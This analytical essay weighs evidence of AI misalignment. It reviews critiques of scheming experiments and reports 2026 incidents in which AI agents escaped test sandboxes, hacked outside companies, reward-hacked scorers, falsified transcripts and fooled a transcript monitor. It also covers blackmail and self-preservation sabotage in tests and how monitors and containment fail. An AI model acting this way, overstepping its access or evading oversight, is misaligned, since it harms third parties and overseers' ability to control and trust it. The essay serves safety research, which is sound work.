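Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute mainly criticize studies of *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They compare these studies to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird." The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unwittingly prompted the signs they hoped to see.

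Critics' first complaint is that much of the evidence is anecdotal. In a famous example, GPT-4 reportedly hired a worker online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and falsely told him it was blind. Later accounts often leave out that a researcher had suggested the hiring website and operated the browser for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues also argue that many experiments lack proper controls. In some of the best-known work on *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed models to do badly and found that they did, which shows that models follow instructions. In other experiments, researchers told a model to finish a set of problems at all costs and also to let itself be shut down, then reported that it sometimes resisted shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might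 waver between them in the same way, and nobody would find that alarming.

Anthropic says its blackmail scenario closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put the model under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues similarly conclude that the experiment shows models can produce blackmail but provides little evidence of how often they would in ordinary use. They do not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. They praise the controls in another Anthropic experiment because it changed only whether the model had reason to expect retraining on a conversation.

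Later work supports much of this criticism. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same set of model responses using different automated judges and cutoffs, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent responses were scored as misaligned. A study that reports a rate of 6% after training on harmful material may therefore not have found an effect specific to that material. Both problems could affect Vaugrante and colleagues' harmfulness scores, which came from a single automated judge, but the rise from 0.07 to 0.71 is too large for these problems to explain.

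Three of the critics, Slama, Summerfield and Luettgau, later ran the 2026 study of donations, which was the kind of experiment they had asked for. They planned much of the analysis in advance, included control conditions and never told the models to act on their preferences.

Researchers who study scheming have accepted part of the criticism. *methodology for inferring propensities of llms*, a LessWrong post, agrees that some of the work is sloppy and attributes many of the disputes to different assumptions about how models make decisions. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) concedes that the experiments are artificial and often lack a clear hypothesis, but argues that they still point to behavior that could become dangerous as models grow more capable.

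One well-documented case proves that a model can do something, and a developer may reasonably add a safeguard on that basis. Some argue that a single example is enough if the worst outcome is catastrophic, but it doesn't show how often the behavior occurs, which a developer needs to know to choose between two models. Summerfield and colleagues make this point with the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out, since one bad call doesn't show whether the player cheats.

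A model has also been compared to an actor who plays a gangster on stage and is not one at home. The comparison is less reassuring when the model has access to a real company's e-mail, because a blackmail message would then reach a real person. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone far more often when it had concluded that the situation was real than when it took the scenario for fiction, so it isn't safe to dismiss the blackmail as acting.

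## Unauthorized actions by AI agents outside planned experiments

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems. The companies were measuring how well their models could hack, not studying misconduct, when the agents left the test and attacked real targets. Investigators later reconstructed these incidents, much as an inquiry does after a shooting, but they had far better records because they could read the agents' chains of thought and nearly every command the agents ran.

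### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest incident began with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof. OpenAI ran it without internet access and with the usual safeguards turned off to measure the models' full ability. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of them have never been solved by any model.

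On July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task began leaving messages on a shared server, and other agents found the messages and replied. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents took part. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Between July 11 and July 13, they got into parts of its production systems, took credentials, and copied private data and code. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity. Agents recognized in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined it anyway.

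OpenAI discovered its role in the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. Hugging Face announced the security incident on July 16. Three days later, an alert about agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems prompted an investigation. That activity had played no part in the attack, but the next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

OpenAI's explanation is *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. Cheating had sometimes earned rewards during training, and it became more common as training went on. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join the message board.

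OpenAI says the agents wanted solutions to the tasks from Hugging Face, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes within hours of finding each other, but they didn't simply submit them because they thought the scorer would check how they had obtained them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

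### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's chronology includes several earlier incidents. Those in May involved agents doing other tasks in training.

| Date | What agents did | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left a note on the shared server asking other agents for a missing file | – |
| May 26 | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
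| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the server and probed the network | An alert went off; on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the unauthorized control, took the server offline and rebuilt it |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Hacking tests had resumed the day before |
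| July 11 | Broke into Hugging Face | – |

The preparation was therefore visible for more than six weeks, but no one person knew about all of it. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response either did not know about the message board or did not understand why it mattered. It concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response.

Hindsight may make the June alert look clearer than it was. An agent in a hacking test will do things that look like hacking, and an outsider would need to know how many similar alerts were false alarms before blaming the staff who let the test continue. The decision to resume on July 7 is harder to defend. By then responders knew that agents had taken control of a server outside their task, and they had closed the routes they knew about without finding out why so many agents were using the server.

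OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about cheating, but the company improved its monitoring after learning what to look for.

### Three Claude models on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs and found that three models had compromised three organizations' systems. In each case, the agent's task was to find a secret in a fictional company's systems. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access.

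Claude Mythos 5 caused Anthropic the most concern. The model reached the internet at about its 30th action, and by about the 70th it had decided to publish malicious software in a public library, from which the fictional company's staff would supposedly install it. It spent most of the run trying to open an account there, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number it needed to register. It published the software at about the 1,400th action. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all run by security companies that examine new software. One of these systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a company's database.

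Throughout, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It has since said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's statements. When the researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that real systems were involved for only 1% of its actions.

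Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with changes. Hints that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to write that they might be, but had no clear effect on what it did. Its remarks about the simulation were therefore a poor guide to its actions. Telling it plainly that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet, however, stopped it from publishing the software by its original route.

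An internal research model behaved somewhat better. Its assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and while searching for it the model reached the internet. It tested whether this was the real internet, wrongly concluded that it was a sealed copy, and broke into neighboring systems. Then it recognized a real company's name, declared the company off-limits and stopped. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When asked whether it would continue if it knew the target was real, it usually said no, but in 210 of those 225 answers it carried on with the task anyway, mostly by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing its plans.

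After failing to break into the fictional company, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real one with almost the same name, noted that it was real, downloaded user data and deleted an account. It never claimed that its target was simulated. The model made the same mistake in four separate runs. When Anthropic paused the run and asked whether it had authorization, the model said yes 75% of the time. When asked who had authorized it, the model always conceded that it had no permission. In replays that included a firm notice forbidding access, it left the company alone.

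None of the original instructions specified which systems the agents could attack. The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which took two unauthorized actions. According to OpenAI, nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. Unclear instructions explain much of what Opus 4.7 did. They excuse Mythos 5 less, because it wrote at one point that uploading its software to the real library would be a real attack and not okay, and then decided that the library was probably simulated.

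Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems, which reads transcripts after the fact, would have caught these runs. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it treated the model's statement that it was in a simulation as true. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. In the internal research model's run, by contrast, the monitor found nothing alarming in the actions alone and would have caught the incident only because the model wrote about the harm it had done.

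### The run that led OpenAI to pause training

The September 20 incident happened during training rather than a hacking test. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent was practicing search tasks on an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in OpenAI's restrictions, got onto the live internet and reached a public chatbot service.

Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown. OpenAI said its safety case, the argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any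 attempt that succeeded.

OpenAI stopped that run and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more security testing.

### How much time there was to intervene

The time between preparing and acting ranged from minutes to weeks. Anthropic says its runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. If each action took about the same time, Mythos 5 took between 7 and 24 hours to get from its plan to publication, which was long enough for someone to notice its attempts to open accounts and find money. Opus 4.7 started attacking the real company almost immediately after finding it, and had begun downloading users' e-mail addresses about 25 actions later. On the same assumption, those actions would have taken between 7 and 25 minutes.

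Opus 4.7 had already taken about 1,800 actions by then, nearly all of them attacks on its assigned target. These attacks would not have worried an observer, because hacking was the task. The useful warning sign was the change of target, and a person who read the log the next morning would have seen it too late. The agents at OpenAI gave much more warning because hundreds of them left evidence over several weeks, but the final stage was also fast. They went from running their first commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access in under 13 hours.

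### Pursuing the task or an aim of their own

Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued any goal beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or hidden what they did. The search for cryptocurrency shows why the purpose of an action matters. Someone who knew only that an AI model had looked for money online would suspect it of acquiring resources for itself. The rest of the transcript shows that the model was trying to get a phone number so it could get an email address, which it needed to open an account and finish a test.

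In a fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 looked even less like a schemer. It accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to quit did not work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, in which it also broke into a third party's machine and read someone's personal information.

The Hugging Face case is less clear-cut. METR found that some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gather information for the group. Agents also tried to disguise how they had cheated, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. It also says the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and that there was little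 evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits behavior that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, which he distinguished from a model developing malicious goals. Transformer compares the agents to a student who will do anything to pass an exam, but calls the incident a textbook case of misalignment. That label seems right, because OpenAI wanted the agents to demonstrate a skill and they pursued a passing score instead. Nothing in the published record suggests that they wanted to harm Hugging Face for its own sake.

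### Responses from companies and lawmakers

Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models while it added other layers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of each major training run before continuing it. Its guidelines include investigating misalignment incidents.

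U.S. lawmakers stepped up efforts in August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). By then, Meta had also disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system during a test.

### What the record leaves out

Some incidents became public only because outsiders found them. In September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The agents had used the wiki to swap tips on cheating in tests. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behavior. Fortune (2026) reported that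 the company noted the industry has no standard for disclosure but did not say when it had learned of the posts.

Other incidents may have gone unnoticed. Anthropic's first search missed the Opus 4.6 case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found nothing else as serious, but a search for internet access would not find an agent that misbehaved entirely inside the company's network. Claude might also have accepted another model's excuses, as the monitor did with Mythos 5.

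The published accounts come mostly from the companies whose models misbehaved. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators' remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts.

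It is also hard to say how often agents behave this way. Anthropic's first review found six offending runs among roughly 141,000, or about one in 23,500, but in most of the others the agent may have had a solvable task or no working route to the internet. The 700 attackers were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that METR says OpenAI launched, but more than half of those that joined the message board. Their decisions were not independent, because they read one another's messages and many ran on the same model. When Anthropic later simulated an impossible task with an apparently open internet, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The rate in ordinary hacking tests is probably lower, because Anthropic designed the simulation to provoke misconduct.

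## How much weight an AI system's actions and statements deserve

Text written by Claude Mythos 5 misled Anthropic's monitor, but text written by the company's research model would have exposed that model. To decide whether to trust a model, a developer has to know how much to rely on its statements and how much on its actions.

The likelihood ratio applies to AI systems as it does to people, but here it compares how likely a misaligned model is to act or speak in a given way with how likely a sound model, one with no unintended aims, is to do the same. Researchers have hardly measured these ratios, so people who disagree about the evidence are often guessing different values for them.

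### Denials, admissions and written plans

Developers train models partly on how to describe themselves, and a model that admits to bad aims in an interview will probably get more training before its release. Misaligned and sound models may therefore deny bad aims almost equally often. Suppose that 95% of misaligned models and 99% of sound ones do so. The likelihood ratio for a denial is then 0.96, so a denial would lower a developer's suspicion that the model is misaligned only from 10% to 9.6%. In a real case, Vaugrante and colleagues' retrained models were harmful but denied harmful intentions.

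With the same figures, an admission has a ratio of 5, which would raise the suspicion from 10% to about 36%. The ratio depends on how rarely sound models make false admissions, perhaps as a joke or in imitation of science fiction. If 4% of them did, the ratio would be only 1.25.

A plan in a chain of thought resembles leakage more than a threat. People often make threats to frighten the target, whereas a model writes its chain of thought to work through a task. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) reports that misbehaving models often write what they are doing in their chain of thought, in phrases such as "Let's hack." It argues that such text could reveal a model's aims even if the model has done nothing wrong yet. Threat assessors value leakage for the same reason.

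A human attacker can plan entirely in his head, so the lack of a remark to a friend is weak evidence that he is harmless. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) starts from the idea that if a harmful act requires reasoning, a model that carries it out should leave incriminating text. Where that holds, the lack of a written plan is stronger evidence of innocence for a model than for a person. The evidence is stronger still if models can't easily censor their reasoning, a limitation that OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes as reassuring.

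A model's chain of thought may not remain a reliable guide to what it is planning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects recent warnings from developers. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier OpenAI models and could do many more tasks without one. Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning was still legible. As models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning, the absence of a written plan becomes weaker evidence that a model has none.

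Training can also make written plans rarer without making models safer. If developers penalize a model for writing about cheating, it may learn to leave out the plan and cheat anyway, much as some active shooters may avoid putting threats in writing.

Davies and Bearman want developers to publish five measurements, including how much better a monitor performs when it can read the chain of thought as well as the actions. That measurement would directly answer much of the question of how much weight a system's actions and statements deserve. They found that at least one developer had reported each measurement, but that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all left out at least one of the five. Reading the reasoning can also make a monitor perform worse, as it did for Mythos 5.

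### A forbidden step in a test

Actions are no better evidence than words if sound models perform them too. Suppose researchers give models a programming task in which they can switch off the log of their own actions, though the instructions forbid it. Misaligned models switch it off in 20% of runs and sound ones in 1%, a ratio of 20. The table assumes that 1 model in 100 is misaligned and shows what happens if role-play or confusion makes sound models switch off the log more often.

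| Sound models' runs with the forbidden act | Likelihood ratio | Chance of misalignment after seeing the act once |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 17% |
| 5% | 4 | 4% |
| 10% | 2 | 2% |

Role-play is a problem in such tests. Google DeepMind's *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes simulated workplaces in which Gemini models misbehaved about 2% to 3% of the time, and up to 8% when the program running the simulation tried to provoke them. The researchers attribute much of this to the models role-playing and pursuing their assigned goal too zealously.

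In one scenario, a model had to summarize a budget that recommended replacing it. Deleting a sentence about wiping the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, cut the sabotage rate from 6.2% to 0.2%. This could mean the model had been role-playing, but a model trying to preserve itself might also have sabotaged less, because the deletion removed its motive. Deleting phrases that described the model as a powerful agent in a sealed environment reduced sabotage further. This is better evidence that the wording prompted role-play, because those phrases supplied no obvious motive, although the rate was already close to zero.

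An interpretability team at Google DeepMind sorted Gemini's runs in three other tests by what the model wrote about its situation. Gemini behaved better when it thought it faced a trap or a safety test, and worse when it took the scenario for a puzzle or fiction. In one run it recognized the scenario as an ethics test, then manipulated data anyway and called the scenario "an incredibly clever puzzle." The team says it has no direct evidence that these beliefs caused the behavior. The team also chose the three tests because Gemini's results were striking, so they don't show how often Gemini misbehaves in general.

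If a model treated the situation as a game, its misconduct is weaker evidence of bad aims, but the model may still be dangerous. As the team points out, a model that readily treats a serious situation as a puzzle could do the same with real users.

A loose definition of the forbidden act also lowers the ratio, as it does for leakage. Summerfield and colleagues criticize an experiment on cheating at chess that counted some unexpected moves as hacks because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent. A model that plays badly but isn't trying to cheat would make such moves too. An attempt to rewrite the positions on the board, which OpenAI's o3 made in 74% of games, is much harder to explain innocently.

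### What a clean record is worth

Under the original figures, misaligned models would behave well in 80% of runs and sound ones in 99%, so a single clean run is weak evidence, multiplying the odds of misalignment by only 0.81. Fourteen clean runs would divide those odds by about 20 if the runs were independent. They would not be independent if the model recognized tests, since a model that behaves well in one test because it recognizes it will probably do the same in the next.

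*Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, a post by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, makes this argument about models that are scheming. It imagines a developer who thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is a schemer and wants only a 1% chance of releasing one. Passing the tests would have to divide the odds of scheming by about 20, but the post suggests that the actual factor might be 2. It offers no data for that guess, but if half of all schemers would pass every test, no number of clean runs could divide the odds by more than 2.

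A scheming model might not even need to recognize tests to evade them. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests, users then run the model 10 million times, and it does something disastrous in one run in a million, chosen arbitrarily. The tests would have about a 1% chance of catching it, but users could expect about ten disasters.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) states the general problem formally. If a model can respond to cues that it is being tested, many different sets of aims may fit everything it does in a finite number of tests but lead to different behavior elsewhere. The test results are then equally likely under any two such sets, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. This conclusion assumes that the alternatives are plausible for real models, which the paper treats as a structural feature of finite testing.

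*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) states that no test before release can detect an "agentic insider threat." The survey defines this threat as an agent that behaves correctly in tests and misbehaves afterward, so the claim is true by definition and gives a developer no estimate of how many models could behave this way. The survey also describes models whose behavior drifts over many sessions, and long-term monitoring could detect that drift.

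Redwood accepts that tests might produce very strong evidence that a model is scheming, but it is difficult to show that a model isn't. Threat assessors have a similar problem. They can open a case because of a direct threat, but they can't close a case just because the person hasn't made one.

### The AI agent as an insider

Very few authors have applied threat assessment to AI, and the closest work borrows mainly from neighboring fields. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) draw on personnel security, which protects organizations from their own staff. Martin once headed the British government's protective security agency. The paper compares human and AI insiders by factors such as access, covertness and whether they had bad intentions before joining or developed them afterward. It suggests that testing AI systems before release could be a rough equivalent of vetting.

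In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) propose that the US government extend its insider-risk programs to AI models with access to sensitive information. One existing practice they cite is engaging people who seem to be on the path to a damaging act, which is close to threat assessment. Their claim that the risk from AI is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff is too strong, since they also acknowledge that misbehavior in adversarial tests may not carry over to real use.

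*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven indicators, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorized acquisition of resources, and defines six warning levels, from no indicators to a fundamental loss of control. An analyst can use the levels to track whether incidents are spreading from laboratories into ordinary use. Like lists drawn from studies of attackers, the indicators have no comparison group. Some also overlap. The definition of scheming includes evading oversight, which often involves deception, so scheming and deception aren't independent signs.

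Assessors who rely on signs of preparation can miss an insider. Like an active shooter who attacks his own workplace, an AI agent may start with all the access it needs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that agents combine an insider's broad access with an outsider's ability to act at scale. An agent that already has permission to delete a database can do so without first doing anything that would worry an observer.

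An AI system may also act before anyone can respond, as Claude Opus 4.7 did. A program can monitor the system in real time, but the developer then has to let the program block actions without waiting for a person, and it will sometimes block harmless ones.

Developers can create some of the missing warning signs by restricting access. Redwood suggests arranging an agent's work so that it could escape only by doing something plainly incriminating. Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, reports that the company's head of security wants permissions to change with each task, so an agent might open a database for one job and be locked out minutes later. An agent that kept trying to open it would then stand out like a stranger at a president's door, rather than blend in like an employee at his own office. Martin and Mercer caution that determined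 insiders can usually get around access controls, but the attempt may still be visible.

### Measuring the ratios

Martin and Mercer write that specialists still struggle to find reliable early signs of human insider risk and know even less about what to look for in AI. But Martin and Mercer also note that automated tests of a model are quick and aren't limited by fatigue, so researchers can repeat a test many times and change one detail at a time.

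Repetition can make a weak sign useful. In the example where misaligned models switch off the log in 20% of runs and sound ones in 10%, seeing it happen in a single run is only twice as likely with a misaligned model as with a sound one. But if a model switches off the log in 20 of 100 independent runs, that result is about 85 times as likely with a misaligned model.

This assumes that every sound model switches off the log in 10% of runs. If some role-play so readily that they do it in 20% of runs, more runs won't distinguish them from misaligned models. A thousand runs of one model, like a thousand interviews with one suspect, provide evidence about only one case. Researchers need many models of each kind to learn how misaligned and sound models differ, but they know of very few that are misaligned in the way that worries them.

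They can create substitutes. In Google DeepMind's other set of tests, Gemini models worked on real internal safety code and had chances to sabotage it. For example, a model reviewed an upgrade to a program that monitors models like itself. No Gemini model schemed without special prompting. The researchers then gave some models a hidden goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models, or encouraged them to act more independently. With these prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview schemed more often than usual in every test.

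The comparison shows that the tests can reveal sabotage and that these models rarely attempt it unprompted. Google DeepMind concludes that sabotage by an unprompted model in such a test would be strong evidence of misalignment. That is reasonable, because a misaligned model would be much more likely to attempt sabotage than a sound one, which rarely does. But the prompted models were partly following instructions, and a model that acquired bad aims in training might be more careful, so a clean result is still weak evidence that a model is sound.

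Records of ordinary use can also provide comparisons. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind's monitor has analyzed about a million coding tasks, and that most of the events it flagged came from misunderstandings or overeagerness. An alert from this monitor therefore usually doesn't mean that the model has bad aims, though it may still be a correct warning that the model is about to delete someone's files.

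The 1 in 100 in the example is invented. Any real developer would have to guess too, because researchers can't count how many models secretly have bad aims, only how often models perform an act. Threat assessors at least know roughly how many people attack public figures each year.

### What to rely on when the evidence conflicts

Most of these authors want several kinds of evidence and disagree mainly about which should count most. Pistillo and colleagues put adversarial testing first, then continuous monitoring and control measures. Anthropic has run simulations on models from six developers, separating cases in which a model obeys a harmful request from those in which it acts on its own motivation against a user's instructions. The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies.

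Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* also favors actions, but because they are more persuasive. It argues that a suspicious reading from inside a model won't lead people to take a costly step, such as withdrawing it, and that they will need to see the model do something wrong that they can understand. This may well be true of executives and officials, but an internal measurement could have a high ratio and still fail to convince anyone. Redwood accepts that such measurements could help researchers find situations in which a model misbehaves.

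Others give more weight to evidence from before the act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, like Davies and Bearman, values written reasoning because it can reveal a plan that hasn't yet caused harm. Google DeepMind proposes also monitoring models' internal activity, which it compares to scanning a person's brain, because written reasoning can be inaccurate. Internal measurements could become more important if models write out less of their reasoning, but researchers would have to measure likelihood ratios for this evidence too.

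Another approach relies less on judging the model's aims. Redwood considers it more promising to argue that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, or that safeguards would stop it even if it tried. Google DeepMind's plan similarly treats agents as potentially rogue insiders in case training has failed to make them safe. This approach is the best basis for deciding how much access to give a new model, because it doesn't depend on unmeasured ratios. But arguments from incapacity weaken as models improve, and limits on access help only if they work. OpenAI and Anthropic both mistakenly believed they had kept their agents off the internet.

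METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* somewhat supports relying on monitoring as a further safeguard. It lists 25 incidents in which an agent knowingly exceeded its task and tried to deceive someone, but none in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident on the list. However, the list has the same bias as studies of foiled plots, because an agent that successfully erased its traces would be much less likely to appear on it.
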